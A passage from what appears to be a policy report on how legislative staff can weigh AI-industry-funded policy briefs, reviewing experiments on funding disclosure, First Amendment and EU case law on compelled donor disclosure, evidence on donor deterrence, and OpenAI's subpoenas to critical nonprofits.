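Policy groups have reputations to protect, which might restrain them. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin game by letting clients rate their advisers and choose between them using other clients' ratings. An adviser earned 75 cents from each client who chose them, and another 50 cents if that client picked a particular jar. When clients did not know about the 50 cents, the advisers' estimates showed no systematic bias. When clients did know, the advisers favoured the jar that earned them the extra money, and clients again did not fully correct for the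 bias. The experiment had only 72 participants, half of them advisers, so it is a reason for caution but does not estimate how think tanks behave.

Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which it helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Readers get no such signal from a group that sincerely believes its sponsor's case.

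In the coin games, the advisers changed their estimates because they knew the listener had been warned. This problem doesn't arise when an aide finds a funder in public records after a brief arrives, because the group has already written the brief. A group that frankly discloses its funding on the cover, however, might make a bolder forecast inside. The group still deserves credit for honesty, but the aide should check the forecast as carefully as if there were no funding statement.

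### Political advertisements

Experiments on political advertising more closely resemble the case of a group with a neutral name. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed people an invented attack advertisement and varied its sponsor. The attack worked better when it came from an unknown group than from the opposing candidate. Disclosing the group's donors removed that advantage. But groups with small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large ones, so viewers seem to have reacted more to the disclosure itself than to who the donors were.

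Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, also tested an attack ad from an unknown group. Participants who then saw information about the group's donors became more supportive of the attacked candidate. Raw Story (2013) reported that keeping the donors secret reduced the ad's effectiveness even more than naming them did. Presumably viewers have to notice the secrecy for this to happen, and a brief without a donor list doesn't draw attention to what is missing.

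Disclosing only the sponsoring group's name may have very little effect on readers. *Reading the Fine Print?* (Lesenyie, 2016) reports experiments with advertisements about ballot measures. In most cases, the usual line naming the sponsoring group had the same effect as no disclosure. Unknown groups persuaded people as well as familiar, credible ones did, and a name such as "Citizens for Safety" could deceive voters. When the advertisement instead named a sponsor that people did not find credible, a significant number rejected its argument. These results help explain why a sponsor would create a front group. The child safety groups that joined the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition behaved much like the voters in these experiments, and two left after learning of OpenAI's role.

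As far as the public record shows, no one has yet run an experiment of this kind on AI companies' political money. The closest is a Politico poll that Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reported in May. In hypothetical contests, respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules. But two thirds of them supported either strict regulation or broad principles for the industry, so many may have been voting against the policy rather than the money. A proper test would keep the candidate's position the same and vary only whether voters learned who had paid.

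Political advertisements in 2026 often did not show voters where the money came from. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs with money from AI executives used names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. The advertisements also seldom showed when they shared a sponsor. Leading the Future, for example, funds both Think Big and American Mission. Koltai found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican supported by American Mission, called him a "MAGA warrior".

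Alex Bores' campaign for Congress in New York is sometimes cited as proof that exposing AI money produces a backlash. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores lost, and he also had national attention and an expensive campaign on his behalf, so nobody can tell from this one race how much the funder's name contributed to his rise.

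### How close the participants were to policymakers

None of these experiments recruited people for their role in making or advising on policy. The economists in Barrios and colleagues' survey come closest, since some advise governments, but they were judging academic papers. The peer reviewers' task was the most similar to an aide's work, and the voters' task of watching a 30-second advertisement was the least similar.

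For *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein gave policy analysts in a Canadian provincial government summaries of policy research and varied whether the authors appeared to belong to a university, a think tank or an advocacy group. The analysts found research more credible when it seemed to come from a university, regardless of its content. They were reacting to the type of organisation rather than its funding, which could mislead them because university researchers also take company money.

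How strongly an aide is likely to react is therefore unknown. The direction of the reaction probably depends on how prominent the disclosure is. People tend to react strongly when they are asked about a funder, but may not react at all when they receive the same information along with a lot of other work.

### Judging first and adjusting second

An office can reduce both errors by having an aide judge the argument before looking up the funder. If the aide has already written down that a cost estimate is sound, seeing a company's name can't change that opinion without the aide noticing, as seems to have happened to Kesselheim's doctors. The aide then records a second figure after seeing the funder, which makes it harder to do nothing about the disclosure, as the peer reviewers did. No experiment has tested this procedure on legislative staff, but it takes a few minutes.

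This procedure works best with two people. A colleague removes the group's name from the brief and gives the text to the aide, who rates each main claim. The colleague searches for the funders and proposes a discount without reading the recommendation. An aide working alone should rate the claims first, then look up the funder, and then check the discount by imagining the opposite recommendation.

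Suppose the aide thought there was a 40% chance that compulsory audits would delay new AI models by six months, and the brief raised this to 60%. The colleague then reports that an AI company paid for the brief. The group's only evidence for the delay is a survey that the company ran among developers and has not released, and the company could approve the text. The note on file could read:

"My confidence fell from 60% to 45% when I saw the funder, because the company controlled the survey and could approve the text. I didn't change my confidence in the count of affected developers, because an analyst had reproduced it from public data."

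Lowering the estimate from 60% to 45% is a judgement, and a colleague who thinks the reduction too small can see the reason for it and argue with it. Taking 39% off the 60% would misuse Barrios and colleagues' figure. The result would be 37%, which is lower than the aide's estimate before reading the brief, so a reason to discount the brief would be treated as a refutation of it. The 39% also describes how much readers distrusted conflicted papers, which may be more or less than those papers deserved.

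The aide should spend less time on the exact size of a gift and more on who controlled the evidence. The aide should ask what rights the funder had over the text, who collected the data, whether the funder chose which data to release, and whether anyone outside the company can obtain them. Similar questions would have uncovered OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems.

A group with good answers should get credit for them. If it says that its funder had no say over the text, the aide can ask for the relevant clause in the grant agreement, with the sums blacked out if necessary. Barrios and colleagues want journals to impose a similar requirement on researchers, who would have to publish their data agreements, with a possible exception for the payment terms. A group can also show a signed waiver without naming a donor to whom it has promised privacy, although the aide would then have to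 trust that the donor has no other ties to the group.

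## What courts allow governments to make groups disclose

An aide can ask any group to say who paid for its brief, but a law that forces the group to answer must satisfy the First Amendment of the US Constitution. The amendment protects speech and, as the Supreme Court reads it, the freedom to join with others in private. The Court has never ruled on a law that makes policy groups name the donors behind their research. Its rulings on membership lists, lobbyists, elections and charities are the best guide to how it would treat such a law.

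### The NAACP's membership list

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued the NAACP for failing to register as an out-of-state organisation, according to Ballotpedia's *NAACP v. Alabama*. A state court barred the group from working in Alabama and ordered it to produce its records. The NAACP produced almost all of them and did not object to naming its officers, but withheld the names of its ordinary members. *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy Chapter 4* says the state court fined the group $10,000 and set the fine to rise to $100,000 if it did not comply within five days. The group still refused, and the fine rose to $100,000.

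The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP in 1958, after weighing the harm of disclosure against Alabama's need for the members' names. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that nobody disputed the evidence of harm. Members whose names had become public had suffered "economic reprisal, loss of employment, threat of physical coercion" and other hostility. Alabama argued that private citizens were responsible for those reprisals, but the Court answered that the state's order would lead to them.

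Alabama had little need for a list of the NAACP's ordinary members. The state said it wanted to find out whether the group was doing business there without registering, but the NAACP had already admitted what it did in Alabama.

After the 1958 ruling, states could still demand some membership lists. The Court left standing its 1928 decision that let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's list. It cited the Klan's violence and its refusal to give the state any information.

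### Lobbyists and the people who pay them

The Court has been much more willing to let legislators find out who is lobbying them. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a federal law that made lobbyists register and report their larger contributors. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that members of Congress could not be expected to investigate all the pressures on them. He added that Congress wanted only to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much", and had not tried to ban those pressures.

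That reasoning fits the aide's problem closely, but the Court upheld the law only after narrowing it. As narrowed, it covered people who collected or received money, had influencing legislation as a main purpose, and meant to do so through direct communication with members of Congress. The Court counted an artificially stimulated letter-writing campaign as direct communication, but the law did not cover ordinary persuasion of the public.

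A case from the year before suggests why. Edward Rumely ran a group that sold political books, and he refused to tell a House committee who had bought them in bulk to give away. The committee had authority to investigate "lobbying activities". In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Court read that phrase as covering only direct approaches to Congress, partly to avoid deciding whether Congress could investigate everyone who tries to change public opinion. Rumely's conviction for refusing to answer was therefore invalid.

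Registration alone reveals little about who is behind the lobbying if the client is a coalition with a neutral name. Congress addressed this in 2007 by requiring lobbyists to name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. The National Association of Manufacturers sued, arguing that companies would avoid controversial causes if they had to be named, and that nobody could tell what "actively" meant.

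In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments. It found that the law would survive even **strict scrutiny**, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it. It also found that the association had not shown that its members faced a realistic prospect of reprisals. This is the most useful precedent for drafting a rule on AI coalitions, because the law required a group to disclose the organisations behind it as well as its own name. The law covered only organisations that both funded the lobbying and helped to run it, so a company that only paid its dues could remain unnamed.

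### Elections and anonymous leaflets

The test that courts now use for most compelled disclosure comes from election law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required political committees to report everyone who gave them more than $100. The Court applied **exacting scrutiny**, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. It accepted three such interests: informing voters about a candidate's backers, deterring corruption, and enforcing contribution limits.

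The Court also allows an exemption for a group that shows a reasonable probability that disclosure will expose its contributors to threats, harassment or reprisals. In 1982 it granted one to the Socialist Workers Party in Ohio.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court freed corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the disclosure rules for that spending. Citizens United had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it without naming donors. It argued that Congress could require disclosure only for messages that openly urged people to vote for or against someone. The Court disagreed, reasoning that disclosure does not stop anyone from speaking and lets voters consider who is behind a message. It cited *Harriss* to show that Congress may require lobbyists to make disclosures even though it cannot ban lobbying.

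A person who speaks on their own behalf has more protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Court struck down the law 7–2 in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It reasoned that readers gain little from the name of a private citizen they have never heard of, and that the long tradition of anonymous political writing deserved protection.

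The Court deliberately left the rules for campaign spending and lobbying in place. It noted that lobbyists have direct access to elected representatives, and that hiding their activities could create an appearance of corruption. A resident who posts an unsigned comment about an AI bill is in much the same position as McIntyre, but an organisation that pays professionals to meet a legislator's aide is not, even if its name suggests a group of ordinary citizens.

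### Challenging a whole law or one use of it

Much depends on which kind of challenge a group brings against a disclosure law. In a **facial challenge**, the group asks the court to strike the law down for everybody. In an **as-applied challenge**, the group accepts that the law may be valid in general and asks the court to stop the government from using it against that group.

In free speech cases, a facial challenge can succeed if a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Suppose a disclosure rule covers 1,000 groups, and the donors of 15 would face real danger. A facial challenge would probably fail because the rule is lawful for the other 985 groups, but each of the 15 could still win an exemption.

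In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), people who had signed a petition against Washington State's domestic partnership law wanted to keep their names private because they feared harassment. But they challenged disclosure for every petition in the state, and most petitions concern subjects such as taxes and budgets, which are unlikely to provoke harassment. The Supreme Court rejected the general challenge and left the signers free to seek an exemption for their own petition.

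### California's demand for charities' donors

Before 2021, California required charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general a copy of their federal tax return, including the unredacted Schedule B, which names large donors. It was one of three states to do so, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The state said it needed the names to police fraud and self-dealing and would keep them confidential.

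Two conservative charities refused to comply: the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which has links to the billionaire Charles Koch, and the Thomas More Law Center, a Christian law firm. Both had filed redacted forms since 2001 without trouble, until the state began to enforce the rule more strictly in 2010 and later threatened them with fines and the loss of their registrations.

Two facts that emerged at trial badly hurt the state's case. First, California rarely used the forms. The trial judge found that only five of about 540 investigations over ten years had involved a Schedule B, and the state did not rely on the forms to decide whom to investigate. When investigators needed a donor's name, they could send the charity a subpoena or an audit letter. Second, the state had failed to keep the forms secret, accidentally posting nearly 2,000 of them on its website.

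The appeals court nevertheless ruled for California, reasoning that collecting every form in advance made investigations more efficient. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2021 by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that preventing fraud by charities was important. But the state was collecting sensitive information from nearly all of its 60,000 registered charities, and SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reported that it would need that information in only a small number of cases. Roberts called this "a dramatic mismatch" and concluded that the state mostly wanted to make its own work easier.

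The ruling made exacting scrutiny harder to pass by requiring **narrow tailoring**. A disclosure rule must fit the problem it is meant to solve, though it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. Roberts drew this requirement from *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), which struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they had joined or supported. Arkansas had good reason to check whether teachers were fit for their jobs, but most of what it asked for had nothing to do with that.

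California lost on a facial challenge because it had no better reason to collect Schedule B, the donor form, from uncontroversial charities than from the two that sued. According to the official summary of *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) on Justia, it made no difference that the state did not mean to publish donors' names, that some donors did not mind disclosure, or that the IRS already had the same information. Roberts noted that federal tax collection might raise different issues, so the ruling did not decide whether the IRS may keep collecting the form.

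The six justices in the majority disagreed about the test. Only Roberts, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett endorsed exacting scrutiny for compelled disclosure in general. Clarence Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, while Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch saw no need to choose because California would lose under either test. All six agreed that disclosure rules must be narrowly tailored. A cautious legislature should therefore write a rule that could survive strict scrutiny, as the coalition rule did in *Taylor*.

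Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, dissented and warned that the decision "marks reporting and disclosure requirements with a bull's-eye". She agreed that the two charities' donors reasonably feared reprisals, and said she would have been sympathetic to a ruling that protected only those charities. But she objected that the majority struck the rule down for every charity, although many donors are happy to have their names on buildings. She argued that in earlier cases, challengers had to show a real burden before the government had to justify the details of its rule.

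Her fear has not come true for elections, where federal appeals courts have since upheld rules in Rhode Island, San Francisco, Alaska and New Mexico that require groups to disclose the donors behind election messages. One group won an exemption from a Wyoming law that covered contributions that "relate to" election messages. The group kept all its money in a single fund, and the appeals court found that neither the group nor the state could say which contributions the phrase covered.

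*Bonta*'s effect on disclosure rules for policy advice is less clear. The case for such a rule is stronger than California's was, because an aide could use the donors' names when reading every brief, whereas California's investigators rarely opened the forms. But a rule that made a think tank name every donor to its research on health, defence and AI, just to inform a vote on one AI bill, would collect far more than its purpose required, much as California's did.

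### A subpoena for donors' names

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for another group that wanted to protect its donors, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. According to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*, state investigators suspected it of presenting itself differently to donors and clients. The state's investigation began in 2023 and led to a subpoena for information that included donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers.

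First Choice sued in federal court, where a plaintiff must have suffered harm or be about to, a requirement called **standing**. The lower courts dismissed the case. They reasoned that only a state judge's order could force First Choice to hand over the names, and that without such an order the subpoena had not harmed it.

All nine justices disagreed. Gorsuch's opinion said that the demand itself did the harm, because people are less likely to give to a group when they know the government may soon learn their names. Several donors had said so in sworn statements. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* explains that the Court compared the subpoena to a sword of Damocles, which has its effect by threatening to fall. New Jersey had offered to keep the names confidential and had exempted people who gave through one web page, but neither concession removed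 the harm.

The ruling settled who may sue and when. The Court did not decide whether New Jersey's subpoena was valid, and it sent the case back to the appeals court. Whitehurst (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center on First Amendment grounds*, accurately called the ruling a procedural victory. New Jersey may still show that it had good reason for the subpoena, since an investigator who suspects a group of misleading its donors would obviously want to speak to some of them.

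The decision still matters to AI policy groups because a group that lobbies for or against AI safeguards can go to federal court at once if a state attorney general demands its donor list. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, a law firm's advice to clients, Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) expect groups to use this as leverage to negotiate narrower demands. They also think donors themselves could sue, probably under pseudonyms.

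Congressional subpoenas are harder to challenge in court because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. For that reason, the Court refused in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena for an antiwar group's bank records. The Singham-linked groups that the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed in July therefore cannot simply sue, as First Choice did. They would more likely have to refuse to comply and raise the First Amendment as a defence if Congress tried to punish them.

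### Arizona's original-source rule

Most disclosure laws reveal only the last organisation to handle the money. Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, which voters approved in November 2022, is meant to trace the money to its original source. *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State*, which the Arizona Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, describes how the Act works.

The Act applies to anyone who uses donated money to spend more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide races during a two-year election cycle, or more than $25,000 in other races. It covers candidate elections and ballot measures. A group above the threshold must report every original source of more than $5,000 of that money, and every intermediary that passed on more than $5,000. It must also keep records of anyone who contributed more than $2,500 and show those records to a state commission on request.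 Its advertisements must name the three largest original donors.

Donors can avoid disclosure by keeping their money out of elections. The group must tell donors that it may spend their gifts on campaign media and that their names may then become public. It must wait 21 days before using a gift this way, unless the donor agrees sooner. The Act also exempts a donor from being named if publishing the name would create a serious risk of physical harm to the donor or their family.

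Suppose an investor gives $40,000 to a nonprofit, which passes it to a second group, and that group spends $60,000 on advertisements about a candidate for governor. If the investor received the notice and did not object, the second group's report must name the investor as the original source and the nonprofit as the intermediary. A donor who gave $4,000 would appear only in the group's private records. Under federal rules, the investor could go unnamed because the money passed through the nonprofit.

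Two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors challenged the Act under Arizona's constitution. They did not bring a federal claim, so the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. The state court wrote its own test instead of adopting the federal one, exacting scrutiny. Under the state test, disclosure must meaningfully further election integrity or transparency without unreasonably burdening speech. The court considers this test no weaker than the federal one, but the dissenting justices disagree.

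The court rejected the facial challenge by four votes to three. The plaintiffs had described threats against their own staff but said almost nothing about the many other groups the Act covers. The court pointed out that donors to campaigns about a local bond issue or a city budget do not usually face retaliation.

The plaintiffs' best argument concerned donors who do not know where their money will end up. Someone might give to a church, which gives to a charity, which gives to a group that buys political advertisements. The majority answered by reading the Act narrowly, so that a group can name only donors who had notice and a chance to opt out. That protects the churchgoer but may leave a gap. The Act does not specify who must notify donors further up the chain. A direct donor must reveal its own sources only if the group asks in writing, and the court noted that nothing expressly requires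 the group to ask.

The dissent also objected that a group that decides to advertise in the last three weeks of a campaign may not have time to wait for donors' answers. The majority replied that the group could ask for permission when it takes the money. That seems right for a group that plans ahead, but one that reacts to a surprise might have to seek an exemption.

All seven justices agreed that the plaintiffs could continue their as-applied challenge. The majority considered the evidence weak because the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone had harassed their donors, and because committees linked to the two nonprofits had published donors' names without apparent trouble. But at this stage a court must assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true. A lower court will now examine whether naming these particular donors would be an unreasonable burden.

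The Arizona majority also offered a way to reconcile the federal cases. It said the Supreme Court protects groups from officials who demand a whole membership list, as Alabama did, and upholds general rules that tie disclosure to particular election spending. This fits most of the cases, but it fits *Bonta* less well, because California's rule was general and applied to charities that the state had no quarrel with. The law on a disclosure rule for policy briefs would be similarly unsettled, because the rule would be general but unrelated to elections.

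### Hungary's law on foreign funding

European law reaches similar results in a different way. In 2017 Hungary required civil society groups to register if they received more than 7.2 million forints (about €20,000) a year from abroad. They had to describe themselves on their websites and in their publications as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad". They also had to report foreign donors who gave 500,000 forints (about €1,400) or more, and the government published the information. A court could eventually dissolve a group that refused to comply.

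The European Commission took Hungary to the EU Court of Justice and won in June 2020. The court accepted that transparency can be a legitimate aim, because some groups have great influence over public life. But Hungary had treated all foreign money as suspect, regardless of who gave it or how the group used it. The court found that this discriminated against donors in other countries and discouraged them from giving, in breach of the EU's rules on the free movement of capital. The court also found that Hungary had violated the rights to freedom of association, private life and the protection of personal data.

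Hungary argued that it was protecting public order and fighting money laundering. The court replied that such reasons require a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and that Hungary had pointed only to a general possibility of one. Roberts similarly objected a year later that California was collecting names from everyone because a few might matter.

The label was part of the problem in Europe, but an American court might have allowed it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the US Supreme Court let the Justice Department classify three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda" under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Court reasoned that the statute used the phrase neutrally and that nobody had stopped the films from being shown. But no US ruling establishes that a state could impose a similar label on a group merely because it received a grant from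 a foreign foundation that did not direct its work.

### Which AI rules would probably survive

The table sorts some likely rules by their chances of surviving a challenge in a US court. The rules marked "safe" closely resemble ones that courts have upheld, but a court could still refuse to apply any of them to a group whose donors are in danger.

| Rule | Prospects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid lobbyists on AI bills must name their clients and their fees | Safe | *Harriss* upheld disclosure of this kind for direct contact with Congress |
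| A coalition must name the organisations that both pay for its lobbying and help to run it | Safe | *Taylor* upheld the federal version, even under strict scrutiny |
| A group that spends heavily on election advertisements about AI must name its large donors | Safe | *Citizens United* and most later rulings support it |
| The same group must also name original sources who had a chance to opt out | Fairly safe | Several appeals courts and Arizona's highest court have upheld similar rules, but the US Supreme Court has not ruled on one |
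| A group must name whoever paid for a brief that it sends to legislators, even if it employs no lobbyist | Doubtful | The reasoning in *Harriss* supports it, but no court has tested it |
| A group must name the donors behind a campaign to change the public's mind about AI | Doubtful | *Rumely* and *Harriss* both avoided extending lobbying rules this far |
| AI policy groups must disclose donors, but groups working on other subjects need not | Doubtful | The state would have to show why AI needs its own rule |
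| Every charity that publishes on AI must give the state its full donor list | Probably invalid | *Bonta* struck down a very similar demand |
| Anyone who hands out a leaflet about an AI bill must sign it | Probably invalid | *McIntyre* protects individuals who speak for themselves |
| Only groups that oppose AI regulation, or only those that favour it, must name donors | Probably invalid | The government may not single out one side of a debate |

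After the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition dropped its ballot measure, election law may no longer have required it to name its sponsor. A coalition rule like the one in *Taylor* would have applied only if the coalition was also lobbying legislators. In that case, it would have had to name OpenAI if the company was still funding the work and helping to direct it.

A legislature would find it harder to require disclosure for Build American AI's influencer videos, which named no candidate and were aimed at TikTok viewers rather than members of Congress. If the videos had asked viewers to write to their representatives about a bill, the legislature could have argued that they prompted the kind of letter-writing that *Harriss* allows disclosure laws to cover.

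All these cases concern what a government may compel, and none limits how a policymaker privately weighs advice. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the rights to speak and to petition do not oblige officials to listen or respond. An aide may therefore ask a group to name its donors, discount its brief if it declines, or leave the brief unread.

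In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. A legislator who threatened to investigate a think tank unless it named its donors would risk a similar lawsuit.

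## What disclosure costs donors and groups

Even if courts uphold a disclosure rule, it can do harm by frightening people out of giving to causes they believe in. How often that happens depends heavily on who the donors are, how much they give and who might be angry with them.

### Why donors want to stay anonymous

Donors have several reasons for staying anonymous, and a policymaker should not give them all the same weight.

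| Reason | How far a policymaker should respect it |
|---|---|
| Fear of violence, threats or vandalism | Fully, for any donor, if there is evidence of danger |
| An employer's displeasure | Strongly, if the gift is too small to influence the group |
| Quarrels with neighbours, colleagues or family | For small gifts |
| Modesty | As a reason to avoid publicity, but not to keep a major funder's name from legislators |
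| Avoiding requests for money | Very little, because it is a nuisance and not a danger |
| Keeping readers from discounting the advice | Not at all, because readers need the name for exactly that purpose |

A donor may have more than one of these reasons and will usually give the most respectable one. Outsiders can't check motives, so a disclosure rule works better if it depends on the size of the gift and the evidence that disclosure would be dangerous.

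Some people think donors should put up with some fear. Justice Antonin Scalia said during the *Doe v. Reed* case that "running a democracy takes a certain amount of civic courage". It is fair to ask that of somebody who pays for a national campaign, but harder to ask it of somebody who gives $100 and could lose their job over it.

### Threats and harassment

The trial in the California case that became *Bonta* produced detailed evidence of harassment against people connected with the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which the US District Court for the Central District of California described in its *Order for Judgment in Favor of Plaintiff* (2016). A contractor working at the foundation's headquarters wrote online that he could easily walk into the chief executive's office and slit his throat. Staff also found him in the garage photographing employees' licence plates. In Michigan, protesters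 cut the ropes of a large tent, which collapsed with supporters inside. Charles and David Koch received death threats that extended to their grandchildren.

Art Pope, a major donor who owns a chain of shops, also received death threats. Some people boycotted his shops, and about 130 picketed them in December 2013, partly because of his ties to the group. He testified that he had considered ending his support.

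The judge accepted that this was less violent and less widespread than what the NAACP's members had faced. But he was unwilling to wait until someone carried out a death threat, and he barred California from demanding this group's donor list.

The evidence shows that the group's leaders and best-known backers were in real danger. The evidence that an unknown person who gave $6,000 would be in danger is weaker, because the victims the judge described were already publicly associated with the group. Protesters found the people in the tent by going to a public event, and would have found them without a donor list. The boycott also differs from the threats, since customers are free to shop elsewhere if they dislike an owner's politics.

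California was still accidentally publishing confidential donor lists when the case came to trial. The day before the trial, the foundation found 38 lists on the state's public website. One named hundreds of donors to Planned Parenthood's California affiliates, which support abortion rights. A state investigator admitted that publishing it could be very damaging. Confidential reporting to an agency therefore protects donors only if the agency can keep their names secret.

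Better evidence about ordinary donors comes from Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. The state published donors' names, as it does for other ballot measures. *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (La Raja, 2013) describes the website eightmaps.com, which mapped the measure's supporters with their names, approximate locations and the amounts they gave. Donors reported death threats, vandalism, business boycotts and harassing emails. The Heritage Foundation's *Compulsory Donor Disclosure*, which argues against disclosure rules, quotes a similar account from Justice Clarence Thomas's partial dissent in *Citizens United*.

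Many of these donors were private citizens, and strangers could find them only because the state had published their details. Neither account gives the share of donors who suffered any harm, so the episode can't be used to estimate the risk to a typical donor. It does suggest that publishing a donor's address adds to the danger, and an aide doesn't need the address to decide how to weigh a brief.

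### Whether publicity stops people from giving

How often harassment occurs doesn't show how many people it deters. To measure deterrence directly, La Raja asked 1,000 American adults in a 2011 survey how much they would consider giving to a local candidate who shared their views. Some saw only the question. Others also read that names appear on the internet, either for all donors or only for those who give more than a set amount ($50 or $100).

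The warnings had no clear effect on people's willingness to give overall. But among those who said their views were very different from those of their family, colleagues and neighbours, the share willing to give fell by more than 30 percentage points when they were warned that every donor would be named.

The $50 threshold also reduced the amounts people offered, from an average of $101 to $48. Many settled on $25 or $50, which would have kept their names private. Among past donors whose views differed from those around them, the average fell from $174 to $32, though there were only 27 such people across the versions of the question. Naming every donor had no clear effect on amounts, although it should have deterred people more. La Raja suggests that a specific figure may have been a stronger cue. If so, some people may have offered less simply because they had just read "$50".

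La Raja also compared real gifts in different states. Candidates for lower houses raised 35 cents per eligible voter in gifts of $100 or less in states where disclosure began at about $50, and 45 cents in states where it began at about $100. The difference was in the direction he expected but was not statistically significant.

Larger studies of actual giving have found less deterrence. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) followed individual contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008. It covered 175,000 contributions and compared 14 states that strengthened their disclosure rules with five that did not, according to the Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?* After the change, past donors in the 14 states were two to five percentage points less likely to give again than those in the other five.

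On average, that meant the loss of less than one donor per candidate. A candidate with 20 past donors would lose one at most. The Public Affairs Council, a professional association, objected that state races are often won by two to five points, but losing 5% of one's donors does not mean losing 5% of the vote.

Wood and Spencer also did not find a larger effect on small donors or on people with unusual political views. However, they studied people who had already given under some form of disclosure, so their data would exclude anyone whom disclosure had always deterred from giving. State records also tend to omit the smallest gifts, which fall below the reporting threshold.

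An experiment on real donors helps explain why the results differ. In *Partisan Interactions*, Perez-Truglia and Cruces (2017) sent letters to almost 92,000 people who had given to a presidential campaign, then used FEC records to see what they gave over the next six months. Some letters explained how to look up anyone's contributions online. One version said no other household in the area had received such a letter, and another said neighbours had received it too. People who got the second version had more reason to expect their neighbours to look them up.

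In areas where 75% of people supported one party, that expectation cut giving by supporters of the other party by 41% and raised giving by supporters of the majority party by 15%. The increase fits a suggestion by the law professors Wood and Gilbert that disclosure might "thaw" more political speech than it chills.

An average across all donors can therefore hide a large effect on some of them. La Raja's survey supports this, since the people most sensitive to publicity were those surrounded by people who disagreed with them. But his figures probably exaggerate the effect, because changing a hypothetical gift has no consequences. Wood and Spencer's figures are more reliable for donors as a whole, but their test for unusual political views might miss someone with ordinary views in a hostile neighbourhood.

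Some donors who seem to have stopped giving may instead have moved their money. Wood and Gilbert point out that anyone who wants privacy can give less than the disclosure threshold or give to a social welfare group. In either case, the donor's name disappears from the records even though the donor is still giving.

All of this research concerns gifts to candidates, and donors to policy groups may behave differently. If the pattern carries over, publicity would most deter donors such as an AI company's employee who gives to a group that wants to regulate the company. Most of the employee's colleagues may disagree with the group, and some of those colleagues decide the employee's pay.

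### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The groups that receive donations can also suffer when someone demands their donors' names. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas in the case. They included Encode (three full-time staff), the Midas Project (one employee), the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

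Encode had worked on Senate Bill 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies, and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. While the bill was pending, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the subpoena's list of demands. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post hostile to the company, reproduces the list in full.

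Several of the nine demands concerned Musk, including one for documents about any gift from him or his companies. Another covered all of Encode's funders and the amount and date of each contribution. A third was for "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said in his case this meant private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

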